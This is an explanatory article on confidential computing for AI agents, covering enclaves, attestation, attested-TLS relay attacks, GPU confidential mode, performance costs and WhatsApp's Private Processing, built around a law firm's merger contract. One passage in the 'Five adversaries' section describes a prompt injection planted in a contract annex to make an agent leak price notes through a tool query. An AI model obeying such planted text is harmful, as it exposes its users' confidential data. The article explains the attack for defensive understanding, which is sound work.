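# Confidential computing for AI agents: protecting documents and tool traffic with enclaves

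## Who can read an agent's data, and what an enclave changes

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another person's computer without letting that computer's owner read the data. The processor encrypts a region of memory, blocks the rest of the machine from accessing it, and signs a statement identifying the code it loaded there, so that a customer can check the code before sending anything. *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards agency by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technique's industry body, includes that check in the definition, so isolation that nobody can verify from outside does not qualify.

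An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls outside services. The agent copies a document from storage to the model, sends pieces of it to a database or a search service, and gives the results to the model alongside the document. Ordinary encryption protects the copies on disks and on the network, but each machine that works on the text must first decrypt it, and whoever controls that machine can then read it.

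### The path of a merger contract

For example, a law firm may be advising the buyer in a secret merger. A lawyer gives the firm's agent the draft contract and asks whether its exclusivity clause conflicts with anything the target company has already signed. To answer, the agent must query a deal register, a database of past and pending transactions that an outside company runs on its own server.

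The contract starts as a file in the firm's storage. The *model client*, the program that holds the agent's conversation, copies the file's text into a prompt, along with the lawyer's question and a list of the tools the model may call. It sends the prompt over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. TLS encrypts traffic only between two endpoints. The receiving endpoint is often a *gateway*, an intermediary that checks the firm's credentials, counts its usage and forwards the request. The gateway decrypts the request to read it, then encrypts it again for the next leg.

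A processor on the inference machine, the server that runs the model, splits the contract into tokens (words and fragments of words) and passes them to one or more graphics processors (GPUs). As the model computes, it stores intermediate values for every token in a key-value cache, which is as sensitive as the text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, cites a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals. With it, one customer of a shared GPU could reconstruct another customer's conversation from data left in its memory.

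The model's first output is a request to look up two company names in the deal register. The model client receives the request and opens a second TLS connection, this one to the *tool server*, the service that holds the register. Many agents format these messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard between model clients and tool servers. The register's operator sees only the query, but the two names together may be worth as much to a stock trader as the whole contract. The tool server returns the matching records to the client, which adds them to the conversation. In the common design, the provider stores no conversation between requests, so the client sends the whole conversation, including the contract, to the model again after every tool call. Each program on the route may also write logs for billing, debugging or abuse detection.

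With ordinary TLS on every link, the plaintext lies as follows.

| Place | What is there in plaintext | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | Nothing, though sizes and timing are visible | Nobody on the line |
| Model client | The contract, the conversation, tool results, passwords for the tools | The law firm, and its cloud host if the client runs in a cloud |
| Gateway | Every prompt and every response | The gateway's operator and that operator's host |
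| Inference machine | The same prompts and responses, in main memory | The model provider and the provider's host |
| Model | The contract as tokens and cached values in GPU memory | The same two parties; the model's output can also carry any of it to the client and the tools |
| Tool server | The query and the records it returns | The register's operator and that operator's host |
| Logs | Whatever each program above chose to write | Anyone with access to the log store, for as long as the logs exist |

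TLS keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but not the provider. A provider can limit later access to the data by contractually promising *zero data retention*, which means it stores no prompts or responses after processing a request. The provider's machines still hold the document unencrypted during the request.

Security engineers sort these exposures by the state of the data. The contract is *at rest* while it sits on a disk, *in transit* while it crosses a network, and *in use* while a processor works on it. Disk encryption protects data at rest and TLS protects data in transit, but neither protects data in use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the term confidential computing for the protection of all three states. The Consortium uses it only for protecting data in use, which is more helpful here because most of the readers in the table get their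 access while the data is in use. Agents make the problem larger than it was for older software. The Consortium notes that they keep long-running context full of personal data and retrieved documents, which a malicious host could scrape from memory.

### How an enclave keeps its host out

A cloud provider divides each physical server among several customers using a hypervisor, a program that gives each customer a virtual machine. The hypervisor can normally read and change all the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Here, *host* means the server, its hypervisor and the company that operates them. An *enclave*, which much of the literature calls a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated region whose memory the host should be unable to read or alter.

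AMD's version, SEV-SNP, is a good one to follow in detail. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain it starting from the chip. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, but they list what the design leaves out as plainly as what it guarantees.

The first protection is encryption. A small separate processor on the AMD chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller over a path that the hypervisor cannot reach. The controller encrypts data going from the chip to main memory and decrypts it when it returns. The merger contract is plaintext in the chip's registers and caches but encrypted in main memory, so a hypervisor that dumps the memory gets only ciphertext. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers.

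Even when a virtual machine's memory is encrypted, the hypervisor decides which physical page stands behind each address the virtual machine uses. With encryption alone, it could save the encrypted page that held Monday's draft of the contract and put it back on Wednesday, and the virtual machine would decrypt the page normally and work from the wrong draft. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and at what address the page belongs. The processor checks this table whenever the virtual machine touches its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears a bit that only the virtual machine can set again, and the next access raises an exception. Because the software inside has already accepted that address once, a second request to accept it means that someone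 has swapped the page, and the software should shut down.

All this happens out of the law firm's sight. A dishonest operator could run the same program in ordinary memory and simply claim that it was in an enclave. So while the chip loads the virtual machine's first pages, it computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. It keeps a running value and folds each page into it:

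new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Changing one byte of one page, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value.

The enclave can then request an *attestation* from the chip, a report of about one kilobyte that the hardware signs. It contains the measurement, the chip's firmware versions, certain safety settings, and 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can fill with any data. The signing key derives from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip at manufacture, and the company publishes certificates that link this key to AMD's root key. The law firm's software checks the certificates against its own copy of the root key, confirms that AMD hasn't revoked any of them, verifies the report's signature, and compares the contents with the values it expects. If the firm supplied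 a random number and it appears in the 64 bytes, the report can't be an old one. The same field can also hold a hash of an encryption key, which ties the report to a particular connection.

Most customers will struggle to compare measurements with expected values. A measurement is 96 hexadecimal digits, and to connect them to a program, a person has to read the source code and compile it with tools that produce exactly the same bytes every time. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how far real projects allow this, the work is slow and needs expertise that most end users lack. A law firm will probably trust somebody else's claim about which program the measurement matches.

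The measurement may also cover less than the firm expects. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in cloud virtual machines of this kind, the initial measurement under SEV-SNP typically includes only the virtual firmware, which loads first. Engineers have since extended it by storing hashes of the operating-system kernel, the initial file system and the startup command inside that firmware. The measurement still doesn't cover what the machine later fetches from a disk or the network, or anything an attacker does to the program after launch.

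The signature can also be forged. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the root signing secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to produce false attestations for those chips. AMD has patched the vulnerability, but the episode shows how heavily users of this design must trust one chip maker in place of a cloud company's entire staff and software.

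Attestation protects a document only if the document's release depends on the result. A *key broker* enforces this condition. The law firm encrypts the contract and gives the broker the key and a list of approved measurements. To read the contract, an enclave must present its attestation to the broker. If the measurement is on the list, the broker sends the key into the enclave, and the contract is decrypted only there. The host can copy the encrypted file but can't read it without the key. The Consortium recommends the same arrangement for agents' passwords and access tokens.

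*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the company behind the AMD primer, describes a broker for a model maker's encrypted weights. The company runs many programs on one confidential machine, and they all present the same attestation because the chip took the measurement before any of them started. A broker that relied on the attestation alone would release one program's secret to any other program on the machine. The company had to add a separate identity for each program, which the system establishes while it runs.

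### Processes, virtual machines and GPUs

Enclaves differ in how much they enclose, and so in how much a user must trust. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

Intel's SGX, the narrowest design in common use, encloses part of a single process. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) treats the processor package, Intel's low-level code and the enclave's own code as trusted, but not the operating system or any other application. SGX is awkward to use because its memory is limited, each entry to and exit from the enclave takes time, and the protection cannot extend to a GPU. Forough and colleagues see it as a place for an agent's most sensitive small parts. The law firm might keep its password for the deal register in an SGX enclave, but it could not run a large model there.

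A *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM) encloses a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs in it unchanged. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA all work this way. Including the operating system makes the trusted computing base larger. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) puts its own small system at 40,000 to 60,000 lines of code and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which contain a complete Linux kernel, in the millions. A confidential VM that boots Linux also contains a complete kernel. The vendor's firmware, which runs beneath the guest, adds more trusted code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) compares the TDX firmware to an entire operating system with its own logic on top. For Arm, *CCX* (2026) counts about 593,000 lines in the trusted firmware it builds on, roughly a quarter of them in a cryptographic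 library.

Large models run on GPUs, so an enclave that covers only the main processor leaves the prompt and the cache exposed once they move to the GPU. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 chip, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU needs a confidential VM on the main processor, which receives the contract first and encrypts it for transfer. The GPU then decrypts it and computes on plaintext in a region of its own memory that the host cannot reach. Anyone who breaks into the confidential VM therefore undermines the GPU's protection too. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what its security engines do by intercepting their messages and reading NVIDIA's patents. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between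 GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

| Enclave | What it isolates | What users must trust | Rough size of the trusted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | Processor, microcode, the enclave's code | Tens of thousands of lines for a small program, plus microcode |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Processor, TDX firmware, everything in the virtual machine | Millions of lines with Linux inside |
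| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Processor, its security firmware and microcode, everything in the virtual machine | Millions of lines with Linux inside |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Processor, trusted firmware, everything in the realm | About 593,000 lines of firmware, plus the realm's contents |
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | GPU memory and computation, for one confidential VM | All of that confidential VM's base, plus the GPU and its firmware | Unknown, since much of the firmware is closed |

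Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU server with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 3% in a well-configured system and by 30 to 40% with some standard software. The difference arises because every job that the main processor submits to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A test program that submitted some 181 small jobs per step ran 2.4 times slower in confidential mode, but only 4% slower when it bundled them into one submission. Confidential.ai has an interest in a low number, but the paired runs and the explanation make this one credible, and Forough and colleagues cite a comparable 4 to 8% for the H100.

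### Computing on encrypted text instead

Two cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes directly on ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer. Secure multiparty computation splits the data among several machines so that no share is useful alone. Neither is yet fast enough for a conversation with a large model. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and found no test on a model above 13 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they project overheads of three to five orders of magnitude over ordinary inference. The fastest family of methods would need about two minutes and 58 gigabytes of traffic per token, after a setup that produces 1.4 terabytes of keys, and another would need more than two hours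 per token. Smaller models are also slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 under homomorphic encryption and took 366 seconds on an H100 to process 128 input tokens, while a merger contract can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, needed 544 seconds to generate each token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites overheads below 7% for enclaves. The cryptography is improving quickly, and *Maverick* (2026) reports generating tokens 10 to 12 times faster than a rival protocol in a data center. One gain of that size doesn't close a gap of a thousandfold or more, but a few more would change the comparison.

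### Five adversaries

An enclave blocks some of the adversaries in the first table but does little against others. The *residual exposure* is what an adversary can still learn when the enclave and the encryption both work as designed, and it varies by adversary.

The network eavesdropper is the easiest to deal with, since TLS already hides the content. Information can still leak through sizes, timing or access patterns, which is called a *side channel*.

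Enclaves are designed to protect data from the cloud host. The host can no longer read the contract in memory or change it unnoticed, but it can still switch the machine off and see when the enclave pauses and for how long. Forough and colleagues rate the protection against other customers on the same server as only partial, because those customers may spy through shared caches. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building, which gives it physical access to the chips. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the hypervisor, but it still depends on that company not attacking the chips with laboratory equipment.

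Protection from the model provider depends on who wrote the code. In many services the provider writes the program that runs inside the enclave, and a measurement identifies that program but doesn't show whether it copies prompts to a log. Asad and colleagues note that for closed-source code, attestation proves that a specific binary is running, but not that it behaves as its vendor says. So the enclave keeps the merger contract from the provider only if someone the law firm trusts has examined the code and found no way for the text to leave. Providers have ordinary reasons to want a way to get data out, such as monitoring. Many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory, the Consortium points out, and since an enclave prevents this, operators have to build other mechanisms, which an auditor would want to examine first.

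The tool operator needs the query to answer it. An enclave around the deal register can hide the query from the register's host. Attestation can assure the model client that it has reached the genuine server program, but not that the records it returns are true. Even with both, the register company can learn that this law firm asked about these two businesses together, unless the company's software hides queries from its own staff.

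Someone who writes a document that an agent reads can obtain the agent's data without access to any machine. In a merger, the other side's lawyers write much of the contract, and one of them could add a sentence to an annex telling the model to include the firm's notes on price in its next query to an outside server. This is a *prompt injection*, text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Forough and colleagues explain that it works because an agent is authorized to act through natural language, and no rule of syntax lets the model distinguish the user's instruction from the planted one. An enclave would not prevent this, because it would still run the agent exactly as measured, pass every attestation check and send the notes over a properly encrypted connection.

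## Sending a document to a model in a GPU enclave: the Stanford protocol

In 2025, Stanford researchers Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat program that encrypts every message on the user's computer and decrypts it only inside an enclave that runs a language model. They describe it in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a blog post they published with the code. They wanted to know how much the protection slows a model down. They warn that no third party has audited the program. The program is a good first case because it is simple, with one user, one model and no tools.

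The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, attached to an AMD processor. A confidential VM on that processor runs the serving program, which receives prompts and passes them to the GPU. Users have to trust their own computer, AMD and NVIDIA. Biderman and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the data center's operators may be hostile.

### The messages

Before the law firm's model client can encrypt the merger contract, it must agree on a secret key with an enclave it has never dealt with, over a line the host can read. The usual method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a secret random number and sends the other a public value computed from it. If the client's number is a, its public value is g^a, where g is a fixed public number. The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly compute a from g^a.

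In the table, H is a hash function and Enc(K: …) means encryption under the key K.

| Step | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client to enclave | A = g^a |
| 2 | Enclave to client | B = g^b |
| 3 | Client to enclave | n, a fresh random number |
| 4 | Enclave to client | The processor's signed report, containing the measurement and H(B, n), and the GPU's signed report |
| 5 | Client to enclave | Enc(K: 1, contract, question), with a signature |
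| 6 | Enclave to client | Enc(K: 2, answer), with a signature |

After step 2, the client raises B to the power a and the enclave raises A to the power b. Both get g^(ab) and derive K from it. The host has seen A and B but can't compute g^(ab) from them. Each session uses new secret numbers, so someone who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt earlier sessions.

In step 4 the client checks AMD's signature and compares the measurement with the one Biderman and colleagues publish for their virtual machine. The GPU's report works in much the same way, with NVIDIA in AMD's place. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, the H100 derives its signing key partly from measurements of its own firmware, and the checking software compares the report's hashes with values NVIDIA publishes. In the Stanford program, attesting both chips takes two to six seconds at the start of each chat, partly because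 it calls services at Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The client sends the contract only after that. The 1 and 2 inside the encrypted messages are counters, which the post calls nonces. If the host delivers the contract twice or swaps two messages, the counter is wrong and the receiver rejects the message. The signatures show that nobody altered a message on the way.

### A genuine report for the wrong connection

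The post lists the key exchange and the attestation as separate steps and doesn't explain how the program links them. The abstract of the workshop version, *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, says only that the system binds the client to the enclave through both. The hash H(B, n) in step 4 is a standard way to link the two. Without such a link, the host could read the whole contract.

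Suppose the processor's report contained n but not B. The host's operator could then place an ordinary program between the client and the enclave. This program picks its own secret number m and answers the client's A with M = g^m, so the client shares a key with the host. When the client sends n, the program passes it to the real enclave and forwards the real report it gets back. The signature is valid, the measurement is right and the random number matches, so the client encrypts the contract under the key it shares with the host. The host decrypts the contract, keeps a copy, opens its own session with the enclave and submits the contract there. The lawyer gets the correct answer and has no reason to suspect that the host has a copy.

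*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The random number can't prevent it, because it proves only that the report is new.

With B in the hash, M won't match the report if the host sends it to the client. The host can send B instead, but then it can't compute the key, because the number b never left the enclave. This works only if the approved program puts nothing but its own public value into the report. If the program attested any value a caller supplied, it would attest M too. TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, therefore accepts no keys from callers and attests a value only if it has detected a live connection on its own virtual machine sending it.

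### Putting the attestation into TLS

Most services already use TLS, and many designers have tried to turn the TLS connection itself into the attested channel. In Intel's version, RA-TLS, the server sends its attestation where a certificate would normally go, and signs the opening exchange, or handshake, with a temporary key that the attestation covers. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that a certificate identifies whose server the client has reached, while an attestation describes the hardware and code the server runs. A client that checks only the attestation will therefore accept any other server that passes the same check. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft at the IETF, the Internet's main standards body, describes the worst case, in which an attacker who has extracted the attestation key of any one machine in the world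 can divert connections to that machine.

Checking a certificate as well makes diversion harder, but the designer must still choose which key the attestation covers. A TLS server uses one key to sign the handshake and a separate Diffie–Hellman value to produce the encryption key. A common design attests the signing key. An attacker who steals that key from the enclave can sign their own Diffie–Hellman value with it and attach a real attestation report for the key. The client then encrypts its data with a key that the attacker can compute.

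In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of binding a report during the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. They found that all seven allowed relays. One affected product was Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a processor flaw.

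The draft gives this vulnerability a severity of 7.5 out of 10, higher than any of the hardware attacks it lists for comparison, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. That seems too strong for the Cocos case, since an attacker who can take keys out of an enclave has already defeated much of its protection. But Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't need to steal a key that is predictable. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes binding only a random number as weak from the start, and binding the server's certificate as secure until the matching private key or the attestation key leaks.

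There are two ways to limit the damage from a leaked signing key. The first, proposed by Sardar (2026), is to complete an ordinary TLS handshake and then request the attestation inside the finished connection. The vendor Privasys switched to this method in September 2026, after the Confidential Computing Consortium's own implementation of the older method had been found vulnerable and archived in July. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still listed Meta's AI service among the vulnerable systems that month. The second, used by TLSLatch, is to attest the server's Diffie–Hellman value for the current connection, while the client holds back all data until the report passes. A thief would then need the secret number behind that one connection. The exchange in the table has the same property, since B is new in every session and K depends on it.

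The Stanford program encrypts the messages themselves and sends them over ordinary HTTPS. The choice between this and attested TLS mostly affects the gateway.

| | Message-level encryption | Attested TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the outer TLS connection can end | At a gateway | Only in the enclave |
| What a gateway can read | Credentials and routing information, but not the contract | Nothing inside the connection |
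| What the client needs | Code to encrypt each message and check the report | Code to check the report, which TLSLatch runs outside the application |
| Layers of encryption on the contract | Two | One |

A provider that wants its gateway to check passwords and count usage will prefer the approach in the first column. The approach in the second is faster for large files. Gu, Chen and colleagues found that TLSLatch completed 64-megabyte requests in 44 to 82% less time than a setup modeled on Alibaba's confidential AI service, which encrypts messages separately. The difference hardly matters for the text of a contract, since Biderman and colleagues measured only milliseconds for encrypting and decrypting messages.

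### From the confidential VM to the GPU

Once the contract reaches the confidential VM, the serving program decrypts it and splits it into tokens. The tokens travel to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The host can tap this connection, so the tokens go through a second encrypted channel, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced on an H100.

When the GPU starts, NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM and a control processor on the GPU agree on a separate shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, with different keys for different engines and transfer directions. The VM encrypts the tokens and places the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the *compute protected region*, the part of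 GPU memory closed to the host. Each transfer advances a counter, so the host can't get the GPU to accept an old ciphertext. Once a GPU computing unit has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from all memory outside the region, so a GPU program can't write the contract where the host could see it. The copy engine encrypts results before returning them.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues then attacked the channel as a hostile host would. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the GPU's control registers read as zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what they mean. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the metadata in plaintext. A host could change the pointers that mark the next command to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Large transfers also took longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. None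 of these findings exposes the text of the contract. However, a model server normally moves its data through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and because much of CUDA's software is closed, the researchers couldn't determine whether confidentiality and integrity hold for that path.

### Where the time goes

The GPU works on plaintext, so its arithmetic runs at normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found almost no computational overhead on NVIDIA's newer B200 and no increase in power use. The slowdown comes from everything that crosses an encrypted boundary, including a fixed delay on each job the processor submits to the GPU.

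Reading back the results can cause a larger slowdown. After each step, the serving program copies the new token from the GPU. Normally this copy runs while the GPU starts on the next step, but confidential mode makes the program wait for it. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on standard software, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput dropped by 39%. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread and patched the serving software in a few other places, the loss on a single GPU shrank to under 1% in most tests.

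Biderman and colleagues had seen the effect of these fixed overheads on the H100 when they ran models of three sizes with and without the enclave.

| Model size | Test | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28.5% slower |
| 8 billion | 4 to 16 requests at once | About 4.6% slower |
| 3 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128, 256-token prompts | 22% fewer queries per second |
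| 32 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128, 256-token prompts | 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| 32 billion | Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more latency |

A larger model spends more time computing between transfers, so the same delays take up a smaller share of the total. Longer prompts have the same effect when the server handles one request at a time. The post concludes that the overhead is negligible for models above 10 billion parameters, although the only such model it timed had 32 billion. The result also depended on tuning, since the workshop abstract reports a 1.87-fold slowdown with a simple PyTorch program. The overhead rose significantly with 32 or more requests at once. Biderman and colleagues discount this as untypical of interactive chat, but a busy provider combines many customers' requests and may well run batches of that size.

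Loading a model takes much longer in confidential mode, because all its weights have to pass through the encrypted channel. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch repeatedly between several models, and throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid measured the transfer slowdown on the B200. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, depending on the test, and at 51.6 without it. At those rates, 70 gigabytes of weights would take 7 to 20 seconds to load, compared with about 1.4. A provider that keeps one model in memory has this delay only once, but one that offers dozens of rarely used models on the same GPUs would have it each time it loaded a different model.

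Running a model too large for one GPU adds traffic between GPUs, which Blackwell chips encrypt. The amount depends on how the provider divides the model. If several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to exchange partial results at every layer, and a long prompt makes those exchanges larger. The law firm's request is a bad case because it combines a long contract with a short answer. On prompts of 32,000 tokens with 256-token answers, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.5% loss for a model whose attention layers were split between GPUs, and a 1.9% loss for a different model whose attention layers weren't split. They had switched off some optimizations to isolate the effect, so a tuned service should lose less. With their recommended settings and a longer answer of 2,048 tokens, the loss on a 32,000-token prompt was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

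### What the serving program can read

The contract must reach the model as ordinary tokens, and the serving program holds the full text before the GPU receives any of it. The client accepts this program because its measurement matches a value published by the researchers who wrote it.

Biderman and colleagues' own demonstration required more trust than their design intended. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used closed-source virtual machine code and a full operating system, so users had to trust Microsoft, even though the protocol is meant to remove the need to trust such companies. The researchers acknowledge this and write that users could avoid it if the virtual machine code were open to inspection, or if they supplied the virtualization software and a trusted operating system themselves.

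Even then, a compromised build machine could insert a leak while compiling the code, before anyone takes a measurement. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference therefore treats the build environment for the enclave's software as a component of the system with its own design principles.

The owner of a commercial model also wants to keep its weights secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a scheme in which the model's owner checks the enclave before releasing the key to the encrypted weights, and the law firm checks the same enclave before sending the contract. If the provider also keeps the serving code secret, the firm still has to trust the provider about what that code does with the text.

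## WhatsApp's private processing and what its auditors found

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, and its owner, Meta, can't read what it delivers. But a language model that summarizes unread messages needs their plaintext. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds this less concerning when the model runs entirely on the phone. Some features need a server, and since 2025 Meta has run the models for those features in enclaves that are supposed to keep the messages from Meta itself. Meta calls the system Private Processing and explains it in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last revised in October 2026. The system now also handles writing suggestions and chats with Meta's AI,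 and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is bringing it to its glasses.

Private Processing has to protect users from Meta, which writes the code, owns the machines and runs the network around them. The Stanford program treated the cloud company as the adversary and trusted the researchers who wrote the code.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Private Processing before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and working machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The consultants assumed attackers among Meta's own staff with physical access to the machines, but they attempted no physical attacks and didn't review the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA. They found no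 sign that Meta could read messages during processing or keep them afterwards. A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its own audit, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group listed another 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Much of Private Processing's design comes from Apple. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system to run its larger models on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple required that the servers keep no user data after a request, that nobody be able to single out one user for attack, and that outside researchers be able to inspect the software. Meta's white paper lists the same requirements under much the same names.

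The big companies' services now differ mainly in whose hardware and buildings a user must trust. Apple's most advanced cloud model runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud (Richmond, 2026, *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*). Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, still promises that Apple neither stores requests nor has access to them (*Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, a German report on a press briefing), but users of that model now depend on NVIDIA's chips and a Google-run building. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, uses Google's own chips, models and data centers. Meta uses AMD and NVIDIA chips in its own data centers and pays two outside companies to run the parts it shouldn't control itself.

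### From the phone to the model

Suppose a partner at the law firm asks WhatsApp to summarize 80 unread messages in the deal team's group. A Meta engineer who had broken into one of the enclaves would want the partner's request to go to that machine. Private Processing therefore tries to keep Meta from knowing whose request it is routing, a property called *non-targetability*. An attacker who wanted a particular user's messages would then have to compromise the whole system.

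The phone starts by getting an *anonymous credential*, a token that proves the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without showing which one. Meta needs it to limit how many requests each user makes. The phone picks a random string x and hashes it to a number H(x). It disguises this number by multiplying it by g^r, where r is random and g is a public number, as in the Stanford key exchange. Then it sends the product to Meta's credential server, which knows at this point that it is dealing with the partner. The server raises the product to a secret power k:

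(H(x) · g^r)^k = H(x)^k · (g^k)^r

The server's public key is g^k, so the phone can compute (g^k)^r and divide it out, which leaves H(x)^k. Later the phone anonymously sends x along with a hash of x and H(x)^k. The server computes H(x)^k itself and accepts the token if the hash matches. The server hasn't received x before, so it can't link the token to the user who obtained it.

In the version that Hess and colleagues examined, Meta could still single out a chosen user's tokens. Phones fetched the public key from Meta, which could have given that user a unique key and used it to recognize their tokens. Meta could also have returned a wrong value to that user alone and watched for the token that failed. Phones now get the key from Fastly, an outside network company that is supposed to give everyone the same one, and the server that issues tokens has to prove that it used the matching secret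 key.

Fastly also runs a relay that uses the Oblivious HTTP protocol to hide the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone encrypts its request for Meta's gateway and sends it to Fastly, which can see the phone's address but can't read the request. Fastly removes the address and forwards the request to the gateway, which decrypts the outer layer of encryption, checks the token and picks a machine. The messages are in an inner layer that the gateway can't decrypt. Fastly and Meta could identify users by combining their records, and only a contract forbids this.

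Meta has since made an exception for some features. Only the choice of machine goes through the relay, and the phone then sends its requests directly to that machine, so Meta may see the user's IP address. In these cases, Meta relies on choosing machines at random from a pool of a minimum size and on strictly limiting retries.

The inner layer is a TLS connection that ends in a confidential VM on an AMD SEV-SNP processor. The server's certificate contains an attestation that covers the certificate's key, a design described in the previous section. This protects the messages from Meta's gateway and network, and from any machine that poses as an enclave. If the attestation fails a check, the phone closes the connection without sending anything. Meta also makes the app that runs these checks, but WhatsApp users already depend on that app for end-to-end encryption.

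This first machine, the orchestrator, sends the messages to a second machine, where a language model on an NVIDIA H100 writes the summary. A third machine uses another model to check the summary's quality. The phone connects only to the orchestrator and relies on its code to check the attestations of the other two. The auditors found that no machine checked the GPUs' attestations, so a device posing as a GPU could have recorded the messages. Meta fixed this before launch.

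The AMD and NVIDIA hardware keeps the host out of these machines' memory. Meta also restricts what the software inside can store or send out. The machines keep no messages between requests, and staff can't log in to them in production. Once a machine is ready to receive messages, only log lines that match an approved list can leave it, and the list is part of the measured software.

### The public log

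Meta releases new system images about once a week, so it can't build a fixed list of acceptable measurements into the app. Instead, it submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare, another outside network company, which records the hash in a public log and signs it. Phones reject any measurement that lacks Cloudflare's signature.

Cloudflare's signature shows only that Meta has recorded the release in the log, since Cloudflare doesn't examine the software. Meta promises to give researchers the matching binary. A Meta engineer could therefore still run a version that copies messages, but doing so would leave public evidence. Users can also export a record of their own requests, with the attestations and signatures, to compare with the log.

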